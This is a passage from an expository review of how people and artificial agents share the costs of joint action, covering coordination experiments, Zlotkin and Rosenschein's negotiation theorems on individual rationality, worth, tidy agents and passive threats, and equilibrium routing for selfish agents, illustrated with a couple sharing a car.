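Azaad and Sebanz (2025), in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, separated time from effort by having partners act at the same time. Two objects lay between two goals, and one player, the leader, chose the goal. One person dragged one object to the "alone" goal, while each person dragged one to the "together" goal. For a given distance, choosing "together" doubled the effort but took about the same time.

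In the first experiment, 10 pairs saw the objects in four positions. With the distance between the goals as 1, the costs and predictions were:

| Distance to the "together" goal | Total dragging together | Total dragging alone | Choice with less total effort | Quicker choice by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Alone | Equal |
| 2/5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Alone | Together |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Equal | Together |
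| 2/7 | 0.57 | 0.71 | Together | Together |

Leaders chose "together" more often at each of the three nearer positions than at the midpoint, and Azaad and Sebanz found no difference among those three. At 2/5 they therefore chose the nearer goal even though it meant more work for the pair. In a second experiment with 12 pairs, leaders' choices showed no detectable difference between trials where they would do the solo job and trials where their partner would, so they were not simply avoiding work.

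The third experiment tested whether people calculate the time at all. A single tap made the objects jump to the goal, so distance had no effect on time or effort. Participants who tapped the objects themselves still chose "together" more often when its goal was nearer than the "alone" goal. When participants tapped a "Go" sign instead, the effect was no longer significant. Azaad and Sebanz conclude that people use distance as a rule of thumb, at least when it is conspicuous. The role of conspicuousness is less certain, because each version had only 10 pairs and a direct comparison found no reliable difference between them.

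This weakens the claim that people add up both partners' effort, but there is still evidence that they consider each other. In the 2019 experiment, when both gaps gave the same total distance, starting players usually took the longer part. Neither a wish to finish quickly nor a preference for the shortest route explains that choice.

The stakes in Azaad and Sebanz's experiments were also tiny. Even where "together" was quicker, it saved at most a fifth of a second, which is hardly worth a careful calculation. They suggest that people may calculate costs properly when a poor choice would waste a lot of time or effort, as when they move heavy furniture. A couple planning a 27-minute drive may well make that calculation too.

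### Settling on a division of work

The experiments so far offered ready-made plans, so they leave out the cost of agreeing on one. In *Strategic Task Decomposition in Joint Action*, Gordon, Knoblich and Pezzulo (2023) distinguish two costs. The *establishment cost* is the mental effort of jointly finding, communicating and adopting a way to divide the work, and is part of reaching agreement. The *monitoring cost* is the attention each partner spends on watching the other while they work, and is part of that partner's role cost. Putting effort into establishing a division of work can reduce the monitoring cost.

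In one test, 24 pairs played an online game without talking. Both players moved around a shared map and had 30 seconds to collect an exact number of red and blue gems, such as six red and two blue. They could either watch each other and keep count, or split the colours so that each could work without watching.

In half of the 80 trials, a counter showed how many gems of each colour the pair had collected. In the other half it showed only the total, which made watching harder. Twelve pairs began with each counter, and all pairs switched halfway.

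Pairs who began with the detailed, easier counter split the colours only loosely. On average, about 77% of a player's gems were of one colour, where 50% would mean no split and 100% a complete one. The figure was about 88% for pairs who began with the harder counter. When the first group moved to the harder counter, their figure rose to about 90%. Pairs tended to keep a division once they had settled on it. When the second group moved to the easier counter, they needed the split less, but their figure stayed at about 85%.

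The pairs who brought the split with them also completed more trials with the detailed counter, about 89% compared with about 78% for the pairs who began with that counter. Practice may explain part of the difference, since the pairs who brought the split had already played 40 trials. Gordon and colleagues also infer the establishment cost from pairs' behavior and early failures rather than measuring it directly.

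The split made the work less equal. When the target was six red gems and two blue, a strict split gave one player three quarters of the work. With the harder counter, the player who did less collected only about 30% of the gems on average. Pairs could have evened this out by swapping a few gems, but they would have had to watch each other again.

### Paying to act together

Even when people can do a task alone, they don't always choose the more efficient way. Curioni and colleagues gave one member of each pair, the decision-maker, a set of boxes to clear from a touch screen by tapping. Alone, the decision-maker cleared all the boxes and scored a point for each. Together, the partners each cleared half and had to tap matching boxes within a fraction of a second of each other. The decision-maker scored only half the points this way, so working together earned points as fast as working alone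 only if it took half the time.

Five experiments tested this choice, each with 20 pairs or 20 single people. Two were controls in which one person chose between using one hand and using both hands in step. Times are per trial in the first three rows and per tap in the last two.

| Experiment | Choice | Chose to coordinate | Seconds without coordinating | Seconds with coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
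| 1 | Alone or together | 76% | 1.58 | 1.80 |
| 2 | One hand or two | 28% | 1.66 | 2.55 |
| 3, with a target score | Alone or together | 75% | 2.10 | 1.75 |
| 4, with stricter timing | Alone or together | 86% | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 5, with stricter timing | One hand or two | 35% | 0.53 | 1.35 |

People were not nearly fast enough together to make up for the lost points in any of the pair experiments. In the third they were quicker together, but they would have had to finish in 1.05 seconds to make up for them. Individuals faced with a similar loss mostly avoided it by using one hand, so they understood the scoring. Curioni and colleagues therefore suggest that acting together has a value of its own, which people weigh against the cost of coordinating.

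The controls don't match the pair task exactly. A decision-maker with a partner made half the taps for half the points, while a person using two hands made all the taps for half the points, so some of the preference for working with a partner may have been a preference for less work. Points also had no effect on the participants' pay, so they gave up little by choosing to work together.

Infants seem to expect the same preference. In *Better Together*, a 2024 study, 14-month-olds looked longer when a character chose to act alone (7.5 seconds on average) than when it chose a joint route that was harder for it (6.0 seconds). Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect. When both routes were joint, though, they looked about equally long whether the character took the hard one or the easy one. They may have expected the character to act jointly without considering how much effort it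 would take.

In *Preferences for costly cooperation are highly individualized*, Lalli (2024) repeated Curioni and colleagues' first experiment with 50 pairs. The decision-makers chose to work together only 44% of the time, which was not reliably different from 50%. Partners sat about three metres apart, out of each other's sight, and each moved a cursor with the handle of a separate machine. In the original experiment, partners stood side by side at the same screen.

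Lalli thinks this distance explains the result. A person standing next to an idle partner may feel pressure to include them or may want to seem cooperative, a possibility Curioni and colleagues also raised about their own experiments. Azaad and Sebanz's results fit this explanation. The partners in their study stood facing each other across a screen, and in the first experiment they chose the joint goal at least 59% of the time at every position.

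The higher cost of coordinating is another possible explanation for the difference. Lalli's participants took 4.82 seconds together and 2.55 alone, a much bigger gap than in the original first experiment. They also chose to work together less often when there were more boxes to clear, which suggests that they took the cost into account. But cost alone can't explain the difference, because in Curioni and colleagues' fourth experiment coordinating also nearly doubled the time per tap, and participants still chose to work together 86% of the time.

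People also varied widely around these averages. Some of Lalli's decision-makers always worked alone, and one worked with the partner almost every time. About three quarters of the reasons they gave Lalli concerned speed, ease or score. Most of the rest were social, such as finding the joint task more fun or feeling sorry for a partner with nothing to do. Someone who cared only about the score would never have chosen to work together, so even the 44% figure is consistent with people placing some value on company.

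Besides the distance, Lalli's experiment used different equipment, and its participants were students with an average age of 18.5, compared with 26 in the original. A direct test would keep the equipment and the task the same and change only whether the partners can see each other.

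## Testing whether either agent is worse off than alone

The designer of a program built to keep its costs down will want to know whether the program's role in a joint plan costs more than working alone. A deal is *individually rational* if it leaves no agent worse off than its *baseline*, the figure used to measure that agent's gain or loss. The simplest baseline is the stand-alone cost.

### Why sharing out tasks never costs extra

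In some settings, coordination can't make anyone worse off. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes two neighbours who drive their children to school. If a child from each family goes to the same school, one trip can serve both, so the parents may gain from a carpool. If they can't agree on a carpool, each parent drives their own children and is no worse off than if the neighbour didn't exist.

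A *task oriented domain* consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a function c that gives the cost to one agent of doing any set of tasks. Doing nothing costs 0, and adding a task to a set never lowers its cost. The cost of a set doesn't depend on what the other agents have to do, so an agent with the task set T1 can always finish it at a cost of c(T1).

A deal in such a domain is a division of all the tasks between the agents. One possible deal is the original division, in which each agent does its own tasks and gains nothing. From there, the agents can repeatedly switch to a division that is better for one of them and no worse for the other. There are only finitely many divisions, so they eventually reach one that they can't improve in this way, which makes it *Pareto optimal*. Every encounter in a task oriented domain therefore has a deal that is both individually rational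 and Pareto optimal.

The guarantee holds even when combining tasks saves no work. In one delivery example, a distribution point lies between addresses a and b, at a distance of 1 from each, and drivers don't have to return at the end. If two drivers serve one address each, each travels a distance of 1. A single driver who serves both travels 3, because the way from a to b leads back through the distribution point. Giving both deliveries to one driver would increase the total distance from 2 to 3, so each driver keeps their own delivery.

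The agents can even handle the same objects. In another example, two agents put pegs into holes or take them out, and one cares only about the black holes and the other only about the white ones. There are enough pegs for both, and each agent has an optimal plan that never touches the other's holes. This looks much like the blocks world, but neither agent can spoil the other's plan.

Side effects remove the guarantee that neither agent is worse off than alone. In the task oriented version of the delivery domain, warehouses have unlimited room. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's state oriented version, room is limited and a driver can't unload at a full warehouse. Suppose a warehouse has room for one more container, and two drivers each want to bring one there from depots 10 units away on opposite sides. Either driver alone would need 12 units of work, 1 to load, 10 to drive and 1 to unload. If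 both come, the second finds the warehouse full and has to load some other container onto the truck to make room, which adds 1 unit. The total is 25 instead of 24. The drivers can't fall back on their two stand-alone plans, because once one driver has delivered, the other's plan no longer works.

### The sum condition and the min condition

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's Theorem 1 gives a test for such cases. It assumes that either agent can take either role and that a role costs the same whichever agent takes it. It also allows a *lottery over roles*, an agreement to assign the roles at random. An agent's cost from a lottery is its expected cost, which is 4 if it has an even chance of roles that cost 2 and 6.

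Let r1 and r2 be the role costs of a joint plan that satisfies both goals. The theorem states that an individually rational deal exists exactly when at least one such plan meets both of these conditions:

- **Sum condition:** the total role cost is at most the total stand-alone cost, so r1 + r2 ≤ c1 + c2.
- **Min condition:** the cheaper role costs at most the smaller stand-alone cost, so min(r1, r2) ≤ min(c1, c2).

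For the proof, number the agents so that c1 ≤ c2 and the roles so that r1 ≤ r2.

First, suppose that the agents have an individually rational deal. Whatever the odds of the lottery, one agent takes each role, so their expected costs add up to r1 + r2. Neither agent's expected cost exceeds its stand-alone cost, so r1 + r2 ≤ c1 + c2, which is the sum condition. Agent 1's expected cost is a weighted average of r1 and r2, so it is at least r1. It is also at most c1, so r1 ≤ c1, which is the min condition.

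Now suppose that a plan meets both conditions. There are two cases:

1. **If r2 ≤ c2,** the agents need no lottery. Agent 1 takes the cheaper role and agent 2 takes the dearer one, and neither pays more than it would alone.
2. **If r2 > c2,** agent 2 would lose by taking the dearer role for certain. Let agent 1 take that role with probability q = (c1 − r1) / (r2 − r1). The min condition ensures that q is not negative, and q is below 1 because r2 > c2 ≥ c1. Agent 1's expected cost is r1 + q(r2 − r1) = c1, exactly its stand-alone cost. Agent 2 expects to pay the rest, r1 + r2 − c1, which the sum condition keeps at or below c2.

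For example, let the stand-alone costs be 4 and 5 and the role costs 2 and 6. Then q = (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1/2, and each agent's expected cost is 4. Agent 1 does as well as it would alone, and agent 2 does better by 1. The proof only requires that some acceptable deal exists, so it doesn't matter that only agent 2 gains.

Applying the same steps to the plan with the lowest total cost among those that meet both conditions gives a deal that is also Pareto optimal. Any deal that was better for one agent and no worse for the other would also be individually rational, so its plan would meet both conditions. But that plan would have a lower total cost, which contradicts the choice of the lowest-cost plan.

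### Three examples with blocks

In the first example, a white block is in slot 1, a black block is in slot 2, and slot 3 is empty. Agent 1 wants the white block alone in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the black block alone in slot 1. Agent 1 on its own would have to move the black block to slot 3 and then the white block to slot 2, at a cost of 4. Agent 2's cost on its own would also be 4. Together, each agent picks up one block and puts it down where the other block was. Each role has a cost of 2, so each agent saves 2.

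The second example has the same white and black blocks, but two grey blocks are stacked in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the white block in slot 2 but not directly on the table, and agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1 but not directly on the table. Alone, each agent could reach its goal with one pick-up and one put-down by stacking its block on the other's. Reaching both goals requires a grey block under the white block and another under the black block, so all four blocks must move and the total cost is 8.

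The lowest-cost plan doesn't split the work evenly. One agent lifts the white block and has to hold it until the other has put a grey block in slot 1, the black block on top of it, and the second grey block in slot 2. The first agent then puts the white block down. Its role costs 2, and the other role costs 6. If an even lottery assigned the roles, each agent's expected cost would be 4, twice its cost when acting alone.

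The third example shows why the sum condition isn't enough. Suppose agent 1 has a lot of rearranging to do and agent 2 only needs one block lifted off another, so their stand-alone costs are 10 and 1. Suppose the lowest-cost joint plan has two roles that cost 4 each. The total falls from 11 to 8, but agent 2's cost rises from 1 to 4 whichever role it takes, so a lottery over roles can't help.

| Example | Stand-alone costs | Role costs | Sum condition | Min condition |
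|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping two blocks | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | Met: 4 ≤ 8 | Met: 2 ≤ 4 |
| Each needs the other's block as a base | 2 and 2 | 6 and 2 | Not met: 8 > 4 | Met: 2 ≤ 2 |
| One agent has very little to do | 10 and 1 | 4 and 4 | Met: 8 ≤ 11 | Not met: 4 > 1 |

In the third example, agent 1 saves 6 and agent 2 loses 3, so a payment from agent 1 could make both better off, but the model has no payments.

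The same joint plan has to meet both conditions. Suppose the agents in the third example have two more plans to choose from:

| Plan | Role costs | Total | Sum condition (at most 11) | Min condition (at most 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the work evenly | 4 and 4 | 8 | Met | Not met |
| One agent does everything | 0 and 12 | 12 | Not met | Met |
| One agent does nearly everything | 1 and 9 | 10 | Met | Met |

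Only the plan with roles that cost 1 and 9 leaves neither agent worse off than alone. Agent 2 takes the role that costs 1, and agent 1 takes the other, which costs it 1 less than acting alone. A planner that returns only the plan with the lowest total cost, as conflict-based search does, would return the even split and miss this plan.

The theorem covers lotteries that swap the roles of a single plan. If the agents can also randomize between plans, they sometimes have an acceptable deal that the theorem doesn't cover. For example, if the plan with roles of 1 and 9 were not available, the agents could split the work evenly with probability 1/4 and let agent 1 do everything with probability 3/4. Agent 2's expected cost would be 1/4 × 4 = 1, and agent 1's would be 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 12 = 10, so each would do exactly as well as alone.

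The test applies to everything the agents want in an encounter taken together, so a gain on one part can make up for a loss on another. Suppose the agents who need each other's blocks as bases also want another two-block stack reversed, which costs 8 for an agent working alone and 2 each if they work together. Their stand-alone costs rise to 10 each. The roles in the joint plan now cost 8 and 4, so both agents save.

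### The couple's roles

The husband and wife fail the sum condition because their stand-alone costs total 35 minutes, while the two ways of sharing the car total 42 and 52 minutes.

Even if the totals had been better, Theorem 1 wouldn't have settled whether either member of the couple is worse off than alone, because they have to end up in different places and so can't swap roles within a plan. They can still draw lots for who drives. If he drives with probability p, his expected travel time is 20 + 7p minutes and hers is 15 + 17(1 − p). He breaks even only if p = 0 and she only if p = 1, so at least one of them is worse off than alone whatever p is.

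When roles are fixed, the test is whether each agent's cost in its own role is no more than its stand-alone cost. Any plan that passes this test also meets the sum and min conditions, but a plan can meet both conditions and still fail the test. This happens with the plan in which the husband drives if his wife counts a passenger minute as half a driving minute. The total cost is then 34.5 and the cost of her role is only 7.5, so the plan meets both conditions. But the husband is still 7 minutes worse off than he would be alone, and he can't take her role instead.

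He might still accept the lift, because he can't make his 20-minute drive if she takes the car, and he may compare the lift with what getting to work is worth to him.

The lift would pass the test if travelling together saved enough time. Suppose a lane reserved for cars with two or more people cut the drive to her work from 15 minutes to 8. He would then arrive after 8 + 12 = 20 minutes, the same as if he had driven alone, and she would save 7 minutes.

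### When a detour to meet another agent pays

Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, study a general version of this problem. Two agents travel through a network of points, each from its own start to its own target, and each wants to arrive as early as possible. Passing a point can take time, as when an agent has to open a gate. At some points the delay is shorter if both agents are there together, but the first to arrive must wait for the other.

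Waiting for another agent can get an agent to its target sooner, even if it causes a delay at first. In one example, an agent could leave a point at time 7 by passing it alone, or at time 8 by waiting for the other agent. If it waits, it reaches its target at time 18 instead of 19, because the two can help each other again further on. An agent that compared only the times for leaving the first point would have gone ahead alone.

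Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents keep their promises, but Shedlezki and Agmon's agents cooperate only as long as it suits them. The paper therefore looks for pairs of routes in *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither agent could arrive earlier by changing only its own route. It proves that two routes with some cooperation are in equilibrium exactly when they meet five conditions:

1. The agents cooperate along one continuous stretch, and neither would gain by leaving it early.
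2. On the way to the stretch, neither agent could start cooperating sooner by changing its own route.
3. Neither agent would gain by staying with the other beyond the end of the stretch.
4. After the stretch, each agent takes its own shortest route to its target.
5. Neither agent arrives later than it would have by travelling alone.

The fifth condition is the test that the couple's lift failed. The other conditions matter because the agents can't rely on promises.

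Without promises, cooperation can unravel from the end. In one example, two agents could travel together through points x1, x2, x3 and x4. Agent 1 does best to leave at x3. If the shared stretch ends there, agent 2 does best to leave at x2, and if it ends at x2, agent 1 does best to leave at x1. In equilibrium they cooperate only at x1.

The agents may also have to take a longer route together to keep cooperation stable. In another example, the quickest shared route between two points passes through a third point where agent 1 would leave. In equilibrium, the agents can cooperate all the way only if they go around that point. Both would arrive earlier by the quicker route if agent 1 could commit to staying.

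Even so, Shedlezki and Agmon prove that every such problem has at least one equilibrium. If both agents plan to travel alone and one could do better, it can join the other on the other's shortest route. The other agent can keep its route and arrives no later than before. The proof extends the shared stretch until neither agent wants to deviate. As in task-oriented domains, the presence of another agent never raises the cost of acting alone.

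They also ran simulations on grid maps to see how much time cooperation saves. The table gives the average travel time in equilibrium as a percentage of the time each agent would take alone. Where there were several equilibria, it uses the one with the lowest total time.

| What varied | Low value | Middle value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of points where cooperation helps | 10% of points: 91% | 50% of points: 53% | All points: 31% |
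| How many times longer a delay is for an agent alone | 2 times: 80% | 10 times: 41% | 20 times: 31% |
| Travel time alone, for the agent with the shorter journey | Under 50: 79% | 200–249: 38% | 950–999: 36% |
| Shortest travel time between the agents as each follows its own best route | 0–10: 75% | 41–50: 83% | 91–100: 98% |

The rows come from separate sets of runs, so the figures are best compared within a row. Cooperation saves the most when it is rewarded at many points, when the reward at each point is large, and when the agents would pass near each other anyway. Longer journeys also help, but the average stays between 34% and 44% for journeys of 200 or more.

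The settings in most of these runs favored cooperation. Except for whichever setting Shedlezki and Agmon were varying, 70% of the points rewarded cooperation, and an agent alone took ten times as long at those points as two agents together.

Shedlezki and Agmon also computed the plan with the lowest total travel time, whether or not both agents would accept it. For journeys under 50, agents in this plan took on average 1.03 times as long as they would have alone, compared with 0.79 times in equilibrium. The plan's total can't be higher than the total for travelling alone, so it must have delayed some agents with short journeys by several times their own travel time to save their partners even more time. For example, if an agent takes 20 minutes instead of 5 so that its partner can save 16, the total falls by one minute, but the agent's journey takes four times as long.

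## Choosing what to compare the joint plan with

The husband's 20-minute stand-alone drive is possible only if his wife doesn't need the car. If he rejects every joint plan that takes him longer, he may reject the best plan available to him.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, show how much can depend on the baseline. Their simulated robot car minimises its own cost plus a penalty for inconveniencing a human driver. The penalty is proportional to the amount by which the human's cost exceeds a baseline, and it is zero if the human does better than the baseline. Charging the robot for the human's whole cost would have made it pay for trouble it hadn't caused, and it might have driven too cautiously. They tried three baselines, each of them the human's lowest cost under a different assumption about the robot:

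- The robot isn't on the road.
- The robot does everything it can to help the human.
- The robot carries on as before, for example at a constant speed.

When the robot changed lanes in front of the human or turned left across the human's path, the three baselines gave the same figure, because under all of them the human would have driven on undisturbed. They differed when the human wanted to turn right and the robot was coming from the left. Under the first two baselines, the human turns at once, so making the human wait counts as a loss, and the robot braked. Under the third, the robot went first, because the human has to slow down anyway and so this added no inconvenience.

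The first of these baselines is the stand-alone cost. The third is close to what an agent gets if the other makes no concession.

### Worth

Zlotkin and Rosenschein argue that it can be rational for an agent to do more work because others are present. If each agent compares the joint plan with acting alone, it counts any wait for the communication line as a loss. If none of the three agents accepts a loss, they never agree on a schedule and none of them can use the line.

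They therefore give each agent a second number, the *worth* of its goal, written w1 for agent 1 and w2 for agent 2. This is the highest expected cost the agent would accept to achieve the goal. An agent's gain from a deal is the worth of its goal minus its expected role cost. If using the line is worth 5 to agent 3, the agent gains 3 by waiting two time units.

Theorem 2 states that Theorem 1 still holds with worths in place of stand-alone costs. The proof doesn't change, because it uses the stand-alone costs only as limits on what each agent will pay. An acceptable deal exists exactly when some joint plan that satisfies both goals meets both of these conditions:

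- **Sum condition:** r1 + r2 ≤ w1 + w2.
- **Min condition:** min(r1, r2) ≤ min(w1, w2).

In the example where each agent needs the other's block as a base, the plan with role costs of 6 and 2 failed the sum condition of Theorem 1. If agent 1's goal is worth 3 to it and agent 2's is worth 6, the plan passes. The role costs total 8, which is less than the total worth of 9, and the smaller role cost, 2, is less than the smaller worth, 3.

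If agent 1 takes the more costly role with probability q, its expected cost is 2 + 4q, which is at most 3 when q is at most 1/4. Agent 2's expected cost is 6 − 4q, which never exceeds 6. Both agents can therefore accept any lottery with q between 0 and 1/4, but they still have to choose one.

Because worth limits only the expected cost, an agent's actual cost can exceed what its goal is worth. If agent 1 draws the higher-cost role, it faces a cost of 6 for a goal worth 3, and it would do better to give up. The deal holds only because the model assumes that agents keep their public promises.

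The stand-alone baseline can also be too lenient. Suppose a goal is worth 5 to an agent and would cost it 8 to achieve alone. A role that costs 6 passes the stand-alone test because 6 is less than 8, but the agent would rather leave the goal unachieved. If the baseline is the goal's worth instead, the agent rejects the role.

Worth has weaknesses too. The agent's designer has to assign it a number, which other agents can't observe. The more work an agent is willing to do, the more it ends up doing, which tempts agents to understate their worth. Using worth also means comparing a deal with not reaching the goal at all, even though the agent may have a better alternative.

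### Four kinds of encounter

With worths in the model, Zlotkin and Rosenschein divide encounters into four types. They ask whether an acceptable deal exists and, if so, whether each agent welcomes the other's presence. The blocks examples illustrate all four, if the role costs shown are the only ones available:

| Type | How the agents see it | Example | Stand-alone costs | Role costs | Worths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
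| Symmetric cooperative | Some deal is better for both than being alone | Swapping two blocks | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 |
| Symmetric compromise | Both accept a deal but would rather be alone | Each needs the other's block as a base | 2 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 5 and 5 |
| Non-symmetric cooperative/compromise | One gains from the other's presence, and the other would rather be alone | One agent has very little to do | 10 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 10 and 5 |
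| Conflict | No deal is acceptable to both | Each needs the other's block as a base | 2 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 3 and 4 |

The last row is a conflict even though the two goals are compatible, because the plan costs 8 and the agents will accept a cost of only 7. Goals can also contradict each other. If agent 1 wants the white block on top of the black one in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the black block on top of the white one in slot 1, no state satisfies both, whatever cost the agents will accept.

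When an acceptable deal exists, the following procedure determines whether agent 1 is cooperating or compromising:

1. If w1 ≤ c1, agent 1 is cooperating. It accepts no deal that costs more than its worth, so every deal it accepts costs no more than acting alone.
2. If w1 > c1, replace w1 with c1, leave w2 as it is, and look again for an acceptable deal. If none is left, agent 1 is compromising. Otherwise it is cooperating.

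For agent 2, the numbers are swapped. In the symmetric compromise example, replacing either worth of 5 with the stand-alone cost of 2 lowers the total to 7, which is less than 8, so both agents are compromising.

The procedure can class an agent as cooperating even when the deal gives that agent a higher cost than working alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the shared-base blocks with worths of 3 and 6 as their example of a compromise. If agent 1's worth drops from 3 to 2, the worths still total 8 and one deal remains, in which agent 1 takes the role that costs 2. The procedure therefore classes agent 1 as cooperating. But the deal they work out for these agents gives agent 1 an average cost of 2.5, half a unit more than its cost alone.

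With worths of 7 and 7, the procedure classes both agents as cooperating. Either agent could get the lower-cost role with certainty and have the same cost as alone, but they can't both have that role. The joint plan costs 8 in total and the stand-alone costs add up to 4, so at least one agent has a higher expected cost than alone, whatever the probabilities of the role assignment. Replacing one worth at a time shows whether each agent could avoid a loss at the other's expense. Testing whether both can avoid a loss under the same deal requires replacing both worths at once, which leads back to Theorem 1.

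The couple can't swap roles, so they have to check each lift separately. Suppose getting to work is worth 40 minutes of travel to him and 30 to her. They can agree that he drives, which takes him 27 minutes and her 15, but not that she drives, because that would take her 32 minutes. When he drives, she travels for as long as she would alone, so under the procedure she counts as cooperating and he as compromising. If getting to work were worth 35 minutes to her, both lifts would be acceptable, and they would have to choose between his preferred lift and hers.

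### Tidy agents

Some agents have no upper limit on the cost they will accept, and others can't put a figure on that limit. They still prefer a lower-cost role, but without a worth they can't calculate how much they gain from a deal. For encounters where both agents have no limit and both know this, Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose a rule of cleaning up after oneself. A *tidy agent* offers to do enough of the joint plan that the other agent's remaining part costs less than that agent's stand-alone cost.

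Let T be the total cost of the cheapest joint plan that satisfies both goals. For agent 2 to bear no more than its solo cost c2, agent 1 has to be willing to bear up to T − c2. Likewise, agent 2 has to be willing to bear up to T − c1. These two amounts add up to 2T − c1 − c2, which exceeds the plan's cost by T − c1 − c2, the group's coordination overhead.

In the shared-base example, T is 8 and each agent's stand-alone cost is 2, so each offers up to 6. Every division of the two roles now satisfies both agents. If they share the excess of 4 equally, each bears 6 − 2 = 4, which is its stand-alone cost plus half the overhead. Whenever the roles can be divided finely enough, equal shares of the excess leave agent 1 with a cost of c1 + (T − c1 − c2)/2.

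The cost of a joint plan can't always be divided finely enough. Suppose the stand-alone costs are 10 and 1 and the only joint plan has two roles that cost 6 each. Agent 1 can't leave agent 2 with a cost below 1, because both roles cost 6. By the formula, agent 2 offers at most 12 − 10 = 2, which doesn't cover either role. The agents can agree only if each also offers at least the cost of the less costly role. Agent 2 then takes on a cost of 6 to achieve a goal that would have cost it 1 alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, who define tidiness formally in a separate paper, report that two tidy agents can reach a deal whenever some joint plan satisfies both goals.

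When the husband drives, he cleans up completely, because the driver bears all the overhead. A tidy wife would offer to drive instead. The blocks agents can draw lots for the roles, so that each bears half the overhead on average. The couple can draw lots too, but their plan takes 10 minutes longer when she drives.

The rule is for an agent to leave the other with less than its stand-alone cost, but the husband leaves his wife with exactly that cost. The difference can matter. In *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests for language-model agents, a party who is indifferent between a deal and walking away may reasonably walk away because of the risk, the effort or their reputation. If the wife counts a passenger minute as half a driving minute, she has a clear reason to accept.

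Tidiness works well when both agents practise it, and it doesn't require a figure for what the goal is worth. But it works badly for agents with limits. If the shared-base goal is worth only 3 to agent 1, a tidy offer of 6 promises twice that. A tidy agent is also easy to exploit, since a partner who offers only its own stand-alone cost can leave the tidy agent with the whole overhead. Zlotkin and Rosenschein find that tidy offers lead agents with private limits to efficient deals, but that these agents have reason to depart from such offers.

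### What an agent gets by refusing

A third approach compares a deal with what would happen if the agent turned it down. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives the usual definition from bargaining theory, in which the *disagreement alternative* is made up of the outside options that each member of a group falls back on if the group can't agree.

The fallback often depends on what the other agent does next. Suppose a taxi would cost either spouse the equivalent of 30 minutes, with the fare converted into time. If they can't agree on a lift, one of them takes the car and the other calls a taxi. Their fallback costs, and the lifts that beat them, depend on who would get to the car first:

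| Who would get the car | His fallback | Her fallback | Lifts that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would | 30 | 15 | He drives her (27 and 15) |
| He would | 20 | 30 | None |
| Either, with equal chances | 25 | 22.5 | Lots, if he drives with a probability of about 56% to 71% |

In the second row he has no reason to give up his 20-minute drive, and she would rather spend 30 minutes in a taxi than 32 driving him. In the third row neither fixed lift works, because each would rather take a chance on getting the car than be the driver for certain. But a lottery in which he drives with probability 0.6 works, because he expects 24.2 minutes and she expects 21.8, and both do better than by racing for the keys. With the stand-alone baseline, no odds were acceptable to both.

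This baseline has the advantage of comparing a deal with something that can happen. It also explains refusals that using worth as the baseline can't. Suppose the stand-alone costs are 10 and 1, the goals are worth 8 and 5, and the only joint plan has two roles that cost 4 each. The plan passes both conditions of Theorem 2 and gives agent 1 a gain of 4 and agent 2 a gain of 1. But agent 2 would refuse it, because it can gain 4 by reaching its goal alone. Agent 1 can't threaten to act alone as well, because that would cost it 10 for a goal worth 8. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this kind of case "no reason to compromise".

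Under the bargaining rules proposed for private worths, if acting alone appears worthwhile for one agent but not for the other, the first may make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or go ahead by itself. Here agent 2 has nothing worth offering, so it goes ahead by itself.

Fallbacks are harder to work out when agents can undo each other's work. In the shared-base example, suppose agent 1 refuses to cooperate and puts the white block on the black one in slot 2, at a cost of 2. Agent 2 then moves the white block to slot 1 and puts the black block on top of it, at a cost of 4. This satisfies agent 2's goal and undoes agent 1's. Agent 1 can reverse this at a further cost of 4, and agent 2 can do the same again. The value of refusing depends on who gives up first, so it can't be given as a single number in advance.

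### Passive threats

An agent can also use a refusal to get a better deal. Weinberger and Rosenschein (2004), in *Passive threats among agents in state oriented domains*, study agents that threaten to do nothing towards a joint plan, which would leave both to satisfy their goals on their own, one after the other. Unlike earlier work on threats, theirs needs no additional assumptions about the domain. They use the possibility of such threats to subdivide the four types of encounter.

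For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 would have costs of 4 and 2 if they acted alone, the joint plan has one role that costs 4 and another that costs 2, and each agent values its goal at 10. An even lottery over the roles looks fair relative to these equal values, because each agent has an expected cost of 3 and an expected gain of 7. But agent 2's cost would be only 2 if it acted alone.

| Outcome | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays |
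|---|---|---|
| Even lottery over the roles | 3 | 3 |
| Agent 2 stays passive and each works alone | 4 | 2 |
| The same joint plan with fixed roles | 4 | 2 |

Agent 2 can credibly threaten to stay passive because it would be better off doing so. Agent 1 cannot counter this threat, since its own refusal would lead to the same result. The problem here comes from the lottery and not from the joint plan, because neither agent is worse off than alone if agent 1 takes the role with cost 4 and agent 2 takes the role with cost 2.

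The threat depends on agent 2 still being able to work at its stand-alone cost after agent 1 has finished. If agent 1's work raised agent 2's cost to 3.5, agent 2 would do better to accept the lottery.

Passivity is more powerful when the other agent would achieve the passive agent's goal by accident. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example in which agent 1 wants a white block on a grey one, and moving it there uncovers a black block. Suppose agent 2 wants the black block uncovered. Either agent acting alone would need two operations, a pick-up and a put-down. One agent can do the job for both, so with an even lottery each expects to perform one operation. Agent 2 can do even better by refusing the lottery and waiting, because it reaches its goal without doing any work if agent 1 goes ahead.

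Whether waiting succeeds depends on agent 1's other options:

| Agent 1's situation | What agent 1 does if agent 2 waits | Result for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal is worth more than 2, and this is its only cheap plan | Moves the white block | Pays 0 |
| Its goal is worth less than 2 | Nothing | Has to pay 2 or accept a deal |
| Any white block will do, and another stands uncovered on the table | Moves the other white block | Has to pay 2 or accept a deal |
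| It could move the white block and then cover the black one again, for 4 in total | Moves the white block and leaves the black one uncovered | Pays 0 |

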